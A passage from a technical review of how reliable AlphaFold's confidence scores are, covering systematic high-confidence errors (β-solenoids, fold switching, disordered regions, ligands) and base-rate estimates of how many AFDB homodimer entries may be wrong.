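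One of the 102 is an enzyme that corals use to make terpenes, a family of natural chemicals. AlphaFold gave residues 137 to 142 a pLDDT above 90, but the predicted backbone there lies mostly outside the density, while the deposited model follows the density closely. In another protein, the prediction did not match the map at a point where the density was broken. The chain may take several shapes there, and AlphaFold's could be one of them.

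Proteins are flexible, so some disagreement between a prediction and any single crystal structure is expected. To measure how much, the team compared 926 pairs of structures with identical sequences, each pair showing the same protein in two crystal forms. A crystal form is one way of packing the molecules together, and in each form the neighbouring molecules press on different parts of the protein's surface. The structures in a pair differ because of the protein's flexibility, experimental errors and crystallographers' different choices. A prediction that differed from the deposited structure by no more than these pairs differ from each other would be about as good as a second experiment.

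This comparison is fair but sets a demanding standard for AlphaFold 2. The 926 pairs were high-resolution structures, whereas the team had chosen relatively hard cases as test proteins. Both structures in a pair also contained the same small molecules, which AlphaFold 2 does not take into account.

| | Median error of Cα atoms | Share off by more than 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| pLDDT above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
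| pLDDT 80–90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| pLDDT 70–80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| pLDDT below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Same protein, another crystal form | 0.3 Å | 5% |

Accuracy falls steadily as pLDDT falls. But even in the highest pLDDT band, the typical error is twice the difference between two crystal forms of the same protein, and the share of residues that are badly off is also twice as large. Flexibility alone is therefore unlikely to explain the errors. Most residues are close to the right place but a few are extremely wrong, so Terwilliger and colleagues recommend reporting the median error together with the share of large errors.

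The 10% can include residues whose scores were right, because the team superimposed each whole prediction on the deposited model before measuring errors. A correctly folded domain in the wrong place therefore adds many large errors, even though a pLDDT above 90 may be right for every residue in it. Much of the excess error is of this long-range kind. For pairs of atoms 4 to 8 Å apart, predicted and deposited distances typically differed by 0.1 Å, the same as between crystal forms of the same protein. At about 50 Å apart, the difference was 0.7 Å for predictions and 0.4 Å for crystal forms. After the team removed gradual distortion, the median r.m.s.d. was 0.4 Å for both.

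To compare side chains without the effect of misplaced backbones, the team grafted each predicted side chain onto the deposited backbone. They excluded residues with a pLDDT below 70 and those touching a neighbouring molecule in the crystal. They counted a side chain as different if its atoms were at least 1.5 Å from the deposited ones, and as incompatible with the data if there was also a less than 1% chance that it fitted the map as well as the deposited side chain.

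| | Different from the deposited side chain | Clearly incompatible with the map |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold predictions | 20% | 7% |
| Same protein, another crystal form | 6% | 2% |

The true error rate probably lies between 7% and 20%, because the test for incompatibility catches only clear cases. Two repeats of the analysis that left out residues whose backbone might have distorted the comparison also gave 7%. The rate is also consistent with the error estimates DeepMind had published.

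AlphaFold predicted the side chains that matter to biologists no more accurately than others. The papers describing the 102 structures name 733 residues, and 53 of them (7%) had a predicted side chain that was clearly incompatible with the map. This small sample gives no evidence that evolution makes such residues easier to predict.

A geometry check would not have found these errors, because the predictions scored better than the deposited models on the usual measures. In the predictions, 98% of residues had favoured backbone angles and 0.2% of side chains had unusual shapes, compared with 97% and 1.5% in the deposited models. A side chain can therefore have ideal geometry and a pLDDT above 90 but still point the wrong way, which is a silent error when no map is available.

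The sample limits how widely these figures apply. Of the residues studied, 86% had a pLDDT above 90, compared with 36% in the human proteome (the full set of human proteins), so the figures for the lower bands are based on relatively few residues. The team also ran AlphaFold themselves, without templates, but this made little difference. For 81 of the proteins, they found the corresponding AFDB models, which had the same median r.m.s.d. from experiment as their own predictions (1.15 Å).

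### When errors of this size matter

Terwilliger and colleagues call many of the predictions astonishingly accurate and consider pLDDT a very useful guide. Whether an error matters depends on the task. Someone comparing distant evolutionary relatives, whose structures may differ by 2 to 3 Å, can ignore a typical error of 0.6 Å or even 1.1 Å. But when fitting a drug into a protein's binding pocket, an error of 1.1 Å may change which atoms touch.

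Molecular replacement is one task that tolerates small errors, because researchers use the diffraction data to correct the predicted model. Kovalevskiy and colleagues at Google DeepMind report that it succeeded with AlphaFold search models for 208 of the 215 structures, and that automatic rebuilding then produced a good model for 87% of the 215.

Their review also covers evidence from outside crystallography. One group treated human cells with a chemical that links residues lying close to each other. They then checked the links against high-confidence AlphaFold models of proteins with no experimental structure, for which people most need the AFDB. In these models, 92% of the links within a chain joined residues that were close enough for the chemical to connect, compared with 89% to 99% in experimental structures. The test is coarse because a link only limits how far apart two residues can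 be, so it would miss most shifted strands or flipped side chains. Another group compared AlphaFold models of 904 human proteins with structures from nuclear magnetic resonance, which measures proteins in solution. The AlphaFold model fitted the measurements significantly better than the experimental structure in 30% of cases and significantly worse in 2%.

### AlphaFold 3 and its open successors

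AlphaFold 3 needed a new way to learn its confidence scores because it is a diffusion model. Such models train on single steps of noise removal, so training normally produces no finished structure to grade. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) solved this by running a shortened version of the full noise-removal process during training and grading the result. The score now covers individual atoms, including those in side chains, DNA and small molecules.

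AlphaFold 3's diffusion model also made one kind of error harder to see, because it produces sharp, plausible local geometry even where the prediction is uncertain. Early versions produced false compact structure in disordered regions. Abramson and colleagues greatly reduced this by training the model on additional predictions from AlphaFold-Multimer, in which such regions appear as long loops. They report that AlphaFold 3's confidence scores are well calibrated, but their test set of recent PDB structures included proteins similar to those in the training data, so the result is weaker evidence for unfamiliar proteins.

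*Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* (2026) compared AlphaFold 2 and 3 on 100 proteins and complexes chosen for their novelty. AlphaFold 3 was more accurate, but neither system's confidence score reliably identified the best of the five candidate structures that users normally generate. Edmunds and colleagues had already found this weakness in AlphaFold 2. Even for single chains, pLDDT ranked a model correctly among five only 34% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Ranking near-identical candidates is harder than telling good models from bad ones, so a score can rank them poorly and still be well calibrated.

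Badonyi and Toth‐Petroczy tested calibration directly for complexes. They treated the PAE of a residue as the radius of a sphere in which the residue might really lie. The probability that it touches a residue in the other chain is then the share of this sphere that falls within contact distance, which they set at 12 Å:

P(contact) = volume of overlap / volume of uncertainty sphere

On two sets of protein pairs with little similarity to anything in the training data, the calculated probabilities closely matched the share of contacts that experiments had found. For example, about 70% of the contacts given a probability of 70% were real. This is strong evidence that PAE is reliable for pairs of proteins.

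The calculated probabilities were poorly calibrated for proteins bound to DNA or RNA. In 30 of 59 such complexes, the predicted structure shared no contacts with the experimental one. Badonyi and Toth‐Petroczy attribute the poor calibration to AlphaFold's structures, not their own formula, because calibration improved substantially when they kept only the complexes with more than half of the true contacts. Users can't make that selection without an experimental structure.

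Scores with the same name from different programs are not interchangeable either. Boltz-2 and Chai-1 are openly available models that follow AlphaFold 3's general approach. *Comprehensive evaluation of artificial intelligence-empowered approaches for protein–aptamer complex prediction* (2026) tested all three on proteins bound to aptamers, short strands of DNA or RNA that researchers select because they bind to a chosen target. For AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1, ipTM tracked the accuracy of the interface fairly well. Boltz-2 gave nearly every complex an ipTM above 0.8, the usual threshold for a high-quality prediction, including several with poor interfaces. Right and wrong complexes were about equally likely to pass it, so a high ipTM from Boltz-2 barely changes the odds that an aptamer complex is correct.

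## Errors that recur despite high confidence

pLDDT is accurate on average but can be much too high for particular kinds of protein. Researchers have found several of these systematic errors, some by accident and others by comparing predictions with experiments.

### Repetitive sequences folded into β-solenoids

Many proteins contain a short sequence repeated many times, usually with small variations. Some of these proteins form a β-solenoid, a long coil in which each turn lies on top of the last. The turns consist mainly of β-strands, nearly straight stretches of backbone that line up side by side.

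In *AlphaFold 2, but not AlphaFold 3, predicts confident but unrealistic β-solenoid structures*, Pratt, Elliott and colleagues (2025) randomly shuffled amino acids from mucin-22, a repetitive human protein, into a unit of 20 residues, joined ten copies and ran AlphaFold 2 on the result. Evolution never shaped this sequence, so AlphaFold 2 should have had little basis for a prediction. Yet it returned a β-solenoid with a mean pLDDT of 90.3, compared with 77.6 for the β-solenoid part of the real protein in the AFDB.

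The model was chemically implausible because it stacked negatively charged glutamic acids inside the coil, where they would repel each other. It had no suitable place for the calcium ions that neutralise such stacks in a few natural β-solenoids.

The team tested how common the problem was by comparing four programs on 78 random units of 5 to 30 residues, each repeated ten times. Of these programs, ESMFold uses a language model of protein sequences instead of an alignment. RoseTTAFold All-Atom, like AlphaFold 3, can also predict complexes with small molecules.

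| Program | β-solenoids among 78 predictions | Mean pLDDT of the β-solenoids |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 32 | 77 |
| AlphaFold 3 | 44 | 61 |
| ESMFold | 25 | 55 |
| RoseTTAFold All-Atom | 8 | 56 |

AlphaFold 3 predicted β-solenoids even more often than AlphaFold 2 did, but with much less confidence. Only two of its β-solenoids scored above 80, compared with 16 from AlphaFold 2, six of which scored above 90.

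Pratt and colleagues did not make any of these proteins in the laboratory, so the case against the models rests on indirect checks:

- **Typical surroundings.** The program Verify3D scores how well each residue's surroundings match those usual for that amino acid in the PDB. Twenty of AlphaFold 2's 32 β-solenoids scored below 0.1, a level that all seven real β-solenoids in the comparison exceeded. Verify3D is a rough guide here, because its own pass mark would have rejected three of the seven real ones.
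- **Simulation.** The team simulated the movement of every atom for a microsecond in two confident models with stacked charges and in one real β-solenoid. The real one kept its shape. One model twisted, and the other began to unfold around the charges.
- **Consistency.** For one sequence, AlphaFold 2's best candidate was a β-solenoid with a pLDDT of 92, and its second best was a long helix with a pLDDT of 87.

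The cause is uncertain. Pratt and colleagues suggest that AlphaFold 2, which does not model ions, learned from calcium-binding β-solenoids that this fold can stack negative charges, and so predicts such stacks even where no calcium could bind. This would not explain the other faults they saw, such as water-repelling side chains on the outside of the coil. Accidental resemblance to known structures explains only a few cases.

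The effect on the AFDB is probably small, because few natural proteins have near-perfect repeats. For four natural families whose repeats have diverged, all four programs predicted a β-solenoid. Perfect repetition does not always produce false confidence, since AlphaFold 2 gives a low confidence score to mucin-1, which contains 12 exact copies of a 20-residue unit. The structure of mucin-22 remains doubtful, because AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3 both predicted a confident β-solenoid for one fragment, while the other two programs predicted a more disordered chain. AlphaFold 3 has reduced the false confidence for artificial sequences, but perhaps not for mucin-22, the natural protein that prompted the study.

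### Proteins that switch between two folds

A few proteins can refold from one structure into a very different one, often when they bind a partner. Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024) tested AlphaFold on 92 of them in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*. Both structures of each protein were in the PDB and probably in AlphaFold 2's training data, which should have made them easier to predict.

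With standard settings, AlphaFold 2 predicted both folds for 11 of the 92 proteins. AlphaFold 3 predicted both for only seven, although the team supplied as many of the binding partners as the AlphaFold 3 server allowed. The team also tried two methods that alter the alignment to produce alternative shapes. Together, all these methods generated more than 280,000 models, which included both folds for only 32 proteins (35%).

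An entry that shows only one of a protein's two real folds is incomplete rather than wrong. But 30% to 49% of each method's predictions matched neither fold, and the confidence scores did not identify these errors. The most successful single method, AF-cluster, runs AlphaFold 2 on small groups of similar sequences from the alignment. About 30% of all its predictions matched neither fold, but the share was nearly 70% among those ranked highest by confidence.

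Chakravarty and colleagues argue that some of AlphaFold 2's successes came from memorizing structures in its training data. Their main example is RfaH, a bacterial protein that helps switch on genes. One end of RfaH normally forms a bundle of helices, but it refolds into a β-sheet when the protein binds to the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA.

The team first ran the network once, without feeding its result back in, and the alignment led to the β-sheet. When they let the network feed its result back, as it normally does, the end turned into helices. The alignment changes slightly each round, but every version gave a β-sheet when the team ran it on its own, so the helices did not come from the evolutionary evidence.

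They then gave AlphaFold 2 only the sequence of the end region, without the alignment. All 25 models were helical, although experiments show that this region forms a β-sheet when it is separated from the rest of the protein. A network that had learned the physics of folding should have predicted the sheet. The result would make sense if AlphaFold 2 had memorized the link between this sequence and its helical structure in the PDB. A general preference for helices is a less likely explanation, because AlphaFold 2 correctly predicted the β-sheet of NusG, a relative of RfaH, from its sequence alone.

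Recall does not help a model predict a fold that is missing from its training data. The team found seven proteins with two folds, one of them missing from the training data, and generated about 280,000 more predicted structures. These captured both folds for only one protein, a relative of RfaH. For the human protein BCCIPα, AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3 both predicted the fold of BCCIPβ, whose sequence is 80% identical but whose experimental structure is completely different. This case is not conclusive, because the experiment captured BCCIPα attached to another protein, and it might adopt the predicted fold when alone. A newer method, AFSample2, has since found the missing fold for another of the seven proteins, though a related sequence with that fold was already in the PDB.

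AlphaFold 3 made a different mistake with XCL1, an immune protein that exists both as a single chain and as a pair of chains with a different fold. It predicted a pair that differed from the real one by more than 16 Å, with a mean pLDDT above 70 in the ordered parts. The contacts in this false pair were almost the same as those within the single chain, so AlphaFold 3 had apparently applied evidence about the structure of one chain to how two chains fit together. AlphaFold 2 predicted the real pair from the sequence alone, a success that Chakravarty and colleagues again attribute to recall.

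### Disordered regions with confident structures

A low pLDDT usually indicates disorder, but a high pLDDT does not rule it out. About 15% of the residues in disordered regions of human proteins, roughly half a million, have a pLDDT of 70 or more in the AFDB. This figure relies on a program that predicts disorder from the sequence, and the share is nearly 30% in human regions where experiments have established disorder.

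One example is α-synuclein, a protein that forms clumps in the brains of people with Parkinson's disease. Its AFDB entry shows long helices with high confidence scores, whereas nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) measurements of the free protein show no stable structure. Checking the entry with disorder predictors could easily mislead a user further, because three of four such programs also classed the protein as mostly ordered.

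A good reply to this criticism is that many disordered regions fold under certain conditions, for example when they bind a partner or when the cell attaches phosphate groups to them. α-synuclein forms a long helix on lipid membranes, much like the one in its AFDB entry. In the about 350 human regions known to fold conditionally, nearly 60% of residues have a pLDDT of 70 or more, four times the share for disordered regions in general. AlphaFold 2 seems to have learned to recognise such regions, which makes its scores useful for finding new ones.

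The alignments probably explain the high scores. High-scoring disordered regions have changed less during evolution than low-scoring ones, and their alignments contain fewer gaps. Only about 4% of the high-scoring regions resemble a sequence in the PDB, so AlphaFold 2 is not simply copying known structures. An alignment reflects natural selection on a protein in all its states, so it can contain evidence of a fold without indicating when the fold forms.

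A high score in such a region may therefore describe a state the user is not studying, and the entry does not name the partner or the condition. Some structures are wrong for every state. The protein 4E-BP2, which helps control protein production, forms β-strands after the cell attaches phosphate groups to it. Without phosphate, part of it forms helices when it binds its partner, eIF4E. The AFDB model includes both the strands and the helices, although the two do not occur together. Nobody knows how many of the other high-scoring regions never fold.

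How tightly a segment is packed gives a partial warning of these errors. Williams, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures*, wrote a program that counts each residue's contacts with other parts of the structure. Confident segments with few contacts are most often long helices that stick out from the protein's core. Many of these fold only conditionally, and others belong in a membrane. The team could not run the same survey for AlphaFold 3 because no collection of its predictions covers a whole proteome.

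### Missing and misplaced ligands

A ligand is a molecule or ion that binds to a protein, such as a drug or a zinc ion. AFDB models leave out ligands, so chemists often add them by docking, in which software tries positions in a pocket and scores the fit. For one large family of drug targets, docking placed known ligands much less accurately in AlphaFold 2 models than in experimental structures, even when the experimental structures were determined without those ligands.

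Despite these errors, the models can still be useful for drug discovery. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* cites studies that searched for new ligands and then tested the candidates in the laboratory. In those studies, AlphaFold 2 models and experimental structures led to similar numbers of ligands, of similar quality. The models may show other shapes that the protein can adopt and that suit different ligands.

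Newer systems, including AlphaFold 3, predict the protein and ligand together, which is called co-folding. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* reports that AlphaFold 3 placed 80.5% of ligands within 2 Å of their true position on a standard benchmark, and 93.2% when given the pocket's location. Such benchmarks may overstate the models' accuracy if the test complexes resemble the training data, and *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* found that accuracy does depend strongly on this resemblance. In some failures the model never generated the right position, and in others it did but ranked a wrong one higher.

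G protein-coupled receptors (GPCRs), which carry signals across the cell membrane, are major drug targets. *AlphaFold3 versus experimental structures* (2024) compared predictions of GPCRs with experimental structures that included ligands. The analysis covered 74 structures, according to Mo (2026) in *Position*. AlphaFold 3 predicted the backbones better than AlphaFold 2 did, but it often misplaced the ligands, especially ions, peptides and other proteins. An accurate backbone is therefore weak evidence that the ligand is in the right place.

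Confidence scores can also favour the wrong position for a drug. *Stable simulations do not guarantee functional engagement* compared AlphaFold 3's predictions for the drug seladelpar with crystal structures released after its training cutoff. For the receptor PPARα, all five candidate models put the drug within 2.6 Å of its true position. For the related receptor PPARγ, the four highest-ranked models were off by about 8 Å, while the lowest-ranked was off by only 3.5 Å.

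A ligand can also change the shape of the protein it binds. Cereblon, a human protein that several cancer drugs target, is open when empty and closed when bound to one of these drugs. EMBL-EBI's *What AlphaFold 3 struggles with* shows that AlphaFold 3 predicts the closed shape in both cases.

### Ligands in pockets that can no longer hold them

In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested how far co-folding models respond to the forces between a protein and its ligand. They altered binding pockets until the ligand should no longer fit, then checked whether AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Boltz-1 and Chai-1 still placed it there. Their main example was CDK2, an enzyme that binds ATP. ATP is negatively charged, and positively charged residues in the pocket help hold it.

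In three separate tests, the team replaced all 11 residues whose side chains touch ATP with glycine, which has almost no side chain; with phenylalanine, which is bulky and repels water; or with residues of opposite size and polarity. All four models kept ATP in place in the glycine version. With phenylalanine, RoseTTAFold All-Atom and Chai-1 still placed ATP entirely inside the blocked pocket, and several predictions contained overlapping atoms.

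These results count as errors only if ATP would really leave, so the team also ran physics-based simulations of the altered proteins.

| Pocket of CDK2 | Share of the time ATP stayed bound in simulation |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 61% |
| All 11 residues changed to glycine | 42% |
| All 11 changed to phenylalanine | 0% |
| All 11 changed to opposite residues | 0% |

The glycine result is not clearly a mistake, because ATP can still touch the backbone in that pocket and nothing blocks its way in. The evidence against the models comes from the other two pockets, where the simulations showed no binding.

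Changing the ligand gave similar results. The team replaced ATP's negatively charged phosphates with positively charged groups, which the pocket should repel. AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved the ligand partly out of the pocket once it carried three positive charges, while the other two models barely moved it. In the simulations, none of the modified ligands stayed in ATP's original position.

CDK2 with ATP was in the training data, so the models might have memorized it. But three of the four models also kept an inhibitor in the altered pockets of MEK1, a complex that was not in their training data. The team then ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes. When AlphaFold 3 had placed the ligand correctly in the original protein, it usually put the ligand in the same position after the team disrupted the pocket. Even among predictions with a confidence score above 80, 42% to 52% kept the ligand within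 2 Å of its original position, compared with 78% for intact pockets.

Masters and colleagues trace this to the models' inputs. A search for relatives of the altered protein will probably find the same sequences and templates as before, because a few changed residues barely affect the overall match. The network then receives nearly the same input and makes nearly the same prediction.

No natural protein has a pocket like these, so the percentages are not error rates for ordinary use. But they show that a model can still predict a position with confidence after the contacts that made it possible are gone. A model whose predictions barely change after 11 mutations is unlikely to be reliable about whether a single mutation in a pocket will stop a drug from binding.

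### Barbed wire, an error that is easy to see

In many disordered regions, AlphaFold 2 models the chain as wide, stiff loops, which Williams and colleagues call barbed wire. The residues in these loops touch almost nothing, and each one typically breaks at least two rules of backbone geometry, for example with a twisted bond or an impossible angle. In human proteins, their pLDDT clusters around 35. The team suspects that AlphaFold 2 has made no real prediction for these residues and has joined them in a default arrangement. The coordinates are meaningless, but users can recognize the problem from the low pLDDT, the shape of the loops or any standard geometry check.

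Other low-scoring regions are harder to judge. Some have acceptable geometry but few contacts, such as stretched helices that lack most of their usual hydrogen bonds. Williams and colleagues call this pseudostructure. Others are well packed and may be nearly correct. Parts of eIF3, a large complex that helps start protein production, scored below 70, and in one subunit below 50, but closely match a cryo-EM structure. Only 35 of 551 human predictions with at least 30 consecutive residues of this kind had an experimental structure for comparison that covered a substantial part of the low-scoring region.

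AlphaFold 3 may make bad regions harder to recognise. Williams and colleagues suspect that, even after its extra training against false structure, it still predicts folded structure in places where AlphaFold 2 produced barbed wire. Pratt and colleagues saw a possible case among their artificial repeats when ESMFold predicted a disordered chain but AlphaFold 3 predicted long helices. Users could still recognise such a region by its low score, but not by its appearance or geometry.

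### Using structural confidence to select for function

A confidence score can also mislead when used to answer a question it was not designed for. Protein designers often generate thousands of candidates and keep those with the highest structural confidence, hoping these are the most likely to work. LoPrete and Jeremić (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, tested this practice on lanmodulin, a protein that binds rare-earth metals. They wanted variants that could distinguish terbium from dysprosium, two metals that are very hard to separate.

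They compared three sets of designs, all of which changed only the metal-binding regions:

- For the structure-confidence panel, they worked out possible binding sites from chemical principles, generated about 10,000 proteins and kept 93, using pLDDT and agreement with AlphaFold's predictions among their filters.
- For the co-generation panel, they used a model that creates a sequence and structure together around the metal, and did not filter the results by confidence.
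- For the function panel, they used a model trained on binding measurements from about 2,500 proteins, many of them lanmodulin variants.

They then made the proteins and measured how strongly each one bound the metals. Boltz-2 supplied the pTM scores.

| Panel | Mean pTM | Proteins successfully produced | Bound terbium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure confidence | 0.90 | 90 of 93 | 15 of 90 (16.7%) |
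| Co-generation | 0.88 | 76 of 104 | 47 of 76 (61.8%) |
| Function | 0.86 | 96 of 100 | 80 of 96 (83.3%) |

The panel with the highest confidence had the fewest working proteins. However, LoPrete and Jeremić work for Aether Biomachines, which develops industrial proteins with function-trained models and so has a commercial interest in this result. The company has not released the data or the code. The design methods also differed between the panels, so the gap does not measure the effect of the selection score alone. Some methods may have produced proteins less like natural lanmodulin, which already binds these metals. The function model also had the advantage of training on the same protein family.

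Comparisons within a panel are more informative because all the designs in a panel came from the same method. LoPrete and Jeremić calculated how often a randomly chosen binder would score higher than a randomly chosen non-binder, where 50% is no better than chance. Boltz-2's overall confidence score achieved 85% in the function panel but only 52% and 53% in the other two. The function model's predictions achieved 79% to 92% in all three. Structural confidence can therefore help identify working proteins in some sets of designs, but a designer would not know in advance which sets.

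A protein can fold as predicted without binding terbium, so the designs that failed to bind may not be silent errors in structure prediction. It is unknown how many of them folded correctly, because nobody determined their structures.

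## Estimating how many entries in a whole database are wrong

Researchers found the errors described so far one protein, or one class of proteins, at a time. Anyone who analyses a whole database also needs to know how many of its entries are wrong. Nobody can check hundreds of millions of structures by experiment, so the estimate has to come from a smaller set of proteins, and its accuracy depends on how well that set represents the database. The protein complexes that were added to the AFDB in March 2026 illustrate the difficulty, because the researchers who produced them published both a test of their selection method and the number of candidates it accepted.

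### Selecting 1.75 million complexes from 23 million

A homodimer is a complex of two copies of the same protein, and a heterodimer is a complex of two different ones. Many proteins form neither and work as single chains, or monomers. AlphaFold-Multimer produces a structure for any two chains, whether or not they bind in nature, so the makers needed a rule for which predictions to believe.

Han, Tsenkov and colleagues, in *AlphaFold Database expands to proteome-scale quaternary structures*, describe the rule. They predicted 23,441,822 homodimers from 4,777 proteomes and admitted the 1,754,242 (7.5%) that passed three filters:

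- an ipSAE score of at least 0.6
- a mean pLDDT of at least 70
- at most 10 clashes between backbone atoms

ipSAE does most of the work. Dunbrack (2025), in *Rēs ipSAE loquunt*, designed it because ipTM averages over whole chains, which makes it sensitive to disordered regions far from the interface. For the human signalling protein KRAS and the part of RAF1 that binds it, ipTM was 0.9. When Dunbrack added 120 disordered residues to each chain, it fell to 0.59, although the binding domains were the same. ipSAE for the longer chains was 0.8.

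The score uses the PAE table:

ipSAE(A→B) = max over i in A of { mean over j in B with PAE_ij < cutoff of 1 / [1 + (PAE_ij / d₀)²] }

For each residue i in chain A, the program selects the residues in chain B whose PAE relative to i is below a cutoff, for example 15 Å. It scores them with the TM-score formula, averages the results, and keeps the highest average for any residue i. The scale d₀ depends on how many residues in B met the cutoff, so the formula scores a few accidentally good pairs much more strictly. Dunbrack illustrates this with RAF1 and RIPK1, which are not known to bind each other. With the cutoff applied, the pair scored 0.459 on the old scale and 0.044 on the stricter one.

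The result can differ depending on which chain comes first. Dunbrack takes the higher of the two values, while Han and colleagues take the lower one, which is more cautious. The AFDB website uses this value to sort the admitted complexes into three groups:

| Label on the website | ipSAE | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high confidence | 0.8 or more | 972,625 | 55% |
| Confident | 0.7 to 0.8 | 438,879 | 25% |
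| Low confidence | 0.6 to 0.7 | 342,738 | 20% |

A fifth of the entries are therefore labeled low-confidence, although the makers describe the collection as high-confidence. A user who downloads the whole set should keep the score with each entry.

### Precision, recall and base rate

To choose the ipSAE cutoff, Han and colleagues tested it on PDB entries released after AlphaFold-Multimer's training cutoff. They used 1,968 homodimers, which should pass, and 2,211 monomers, which should fail. They reported two results for the cutoff of 0.6:

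- **Precision** is the share of accepted candidates that are real homodimers. It was 0.859.
- **Recall** is the share of real homodimers that the cutoff accepts. It was 0.655.

These two figures are enough to work out the approximate counts behind them:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1,968 homodimers | 1,289 | 679 |
| 2,211 monomers | 212 | 1,999 |

The false-positive rate, the share of monomers that the cutoff wrongly accepts, is 212/2,211, or about 9.6%.

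It would be a mistake to conclude that 86% of the complexes in the AFDB are real. Precision depends on the base rate, which is the share of all candidates that truly form homodimers. Writing b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate:

precision = b × r / [b × r + (1 − b) × f]

In the test, 47% of the proteins were homodimers. If the cutoff had the same recall and false-positive rate in a collection where 20% were homodimers, precision would be 63%. If only 5% were homodimers, it would be 26%. Precision falls because there are more monomers for every homodimer, so a larger share of the proteins that pass the cutoff are monomers.

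Nobody knows the base rate for the 23.4 million candidates. *Reliable identification of homodimers using AlphaFold* (Narrowe and Elofsson, 2026) cites an estimate of 20% to 45%, based on AlphaFold predictions, with the higher figure for bacteria and archaea. *Rapid and accurate prediction of protein homo-oligomer symmetry using Seq2Symm*, which used a different model, put the share at 35% for human proteins, compared with 21% in the earlier work. The two estimates were close for the bacterium *E. coli*, at 42% and 44%.

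Han and colleagues counted an accepted prediction as real if the PDB lists the protein as a homodimer, even if AlphaFold joined the two chains in the wrong way. But some of the 212 apparent errors may be real homodimers, because a protein that crystallised as a monomer may pair up under other conditions. Narrowe and Elofsson stress how hard it is to confirm that a protein never forms a homodimer.

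### Why the test result does not carry over to the database

The number of accepted candidates provides a check on these rates. The share of candidates that pass should be:

pass rate = b × r + (1 − b) × f

The expected pass rate is an average of recall (65.5%) and the false-positive rate (9.6%), weighted by the base rate, so it must lie between them. Only 7.5% of the candidates passed, which is below the 9.6% expected from a database with no homodimers. At a base rate of 20%, the expected pass rate is about 21%.

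The other two filters probably explain only part of the gap between 21% and 7.5%. The test rates describe the ipSAE cutoff alone, while the 7.5% had to pass all three filters. But Han and colleagues report that the pLDDT filter excluded only about 15% of the data, and that few models with a high ipSAE had many clashes. Recall, the false-positive rate or both are therefore probably lower in the database than in the test.

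This is plausible given the kinds of protein involved. Dunbrack notes that chains in PDB entries are mostly ordered, while full UniProt sequences often include long disordered stretches. AlphaFold may predict no convincing interface for many such proteins, which would reduce false positives but also cause the filters to miss real homodimers. Proteins from archaea and bacteria, which tend to be shorter and more compact, passed at more than three times the rate of those from fungi, plants and animals.

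How much could this matter? The following calculation is an illustration and not a result from Han and colleagues. It makes four assumptions:

- Recall is still 65.5%.
- The false-positive rate is unknown but lower than in the test.
- Both rates apply to the three filters together and are the same for all kinds of protein.
- An entry is wrong if the protein does not form a homodimer.

Given r and f, the pass rate of 7.5% determines the base rate, b = (pass rate − f) / (r − f), which in turn determines the precision.

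| False-positive rate | Implied base rate | Precision | Wrong entries among 1.75 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 88% | 210,000 |
| 3% | 7% | 63% | 650,000 |
| 5% | 4% | 36% | 1.1 million |

An increase of four percentage points in the false-positive rate is enough to turn a mostly correct collection into a mostly wrong one, because monomers far outnumber the accepted entries. Accepting 5% of some 22 million monomers by mistake would make 1.1 million of the 1.75 million entries wrong.

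The assumption about recall is doubtful. Narrowe and Elofsson ran AlphaFold on 716 homodimers and 1,367 proteins not known to form homodimers. All were new to the PDB, and none was a near copy of an older entry. With a cutoff that accepted only 1% of the non-homodimers, AlphaFold found 22% of the homodimers. With a cutoff that accepted 5%, it found 59%. ipSAE did no better than AlphaFold's own scores.

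Using these pairs of rates hardly changes the calculated precision, which becomes 91% for a false-positive rate of 1% and stays at 36% for a rate of 5%. In the 1% case, however, the implied base rate rises from 10% to 31%, which is within the range of published estimates. This suggests that the filters miss most real homodimers. If at least 20% of the candidates form homodimers, a pass rate of 7.5% means that recall cannot exceed 37%, even if every accepted entry is correct. The absence of a complex from the AFDB website is therefore weak evidence that a protein works alone.

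Narrowe and Elofsson's rates don't establish the database's precision either, because they come from changing the cutoff for the same proteins. The AFDB kept the cutoff and applied it to different proteins. Estimating its precision directly would require laboratory results for a random sample of the candidates.

Han and colleagues also tested whether the admitted complexes were consistent with each other. They grouped proteins whose sequences were at least 98% identical and compared each complex with a representative of its group. In 95.9% of cases the structures were very similar, with a TM-score above 0.8. This test is useful because large differences between near-identical proteins would have pointed to a fault in the computation. But AlphaFold receives almost the same input for such proteins, so the agreement would be just as high if it made the same mistake for a whole family.

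Narrowe and Elofsson found signs of such shared mistakes. The highest-scoring non-homodimers tended to have relatives that do pair with copies of themselves, so AlphaFold may be attributing the relatives' behaviour to proteins that have lost it. Adding information about relatives to AlphaFold's scores raised the share of homodimers found at a 1% false-positive rate from 27% to 36% on a separate test set, though the set was too small to rule out chance. *When can AlphaFold predict the oligomeric states of proteins?* reports that predicting how many chains a complex contains remains difficult for proteins with no close relative in the training data.

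### Why the heterodimers had to wait

The project also predicted 7,620,644 heterodimers, of which 56,956 (0.7%) passed the same three filters. Han and colleagues did not add them to the March release. Pairs were more likely to pass if their chains were similar in length and sequence, which suggested that filters developed for homodimers were selecting heterodimers that resemble homodimers. The group plans to recalibrate the cutoffs before adding heterodimers to a release.

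Heterodimers are a harder problem, even when the scores work well, because so few pairs of proteins bind. In Narrowe and Elofsson's tests, AlphaFold was much better at recognising heterodimers, finding 81% of them at a 1% false-positive rate. But they estimate that two randomly chosen proteins have a less than 0.1% chance of binding. A million random pairs would therefore include at most 1,000 real heterodimers. AlphaFold would find at most 810 of these and also report about 10,000 false ones, so at most about one in 13 of its hits would be real.

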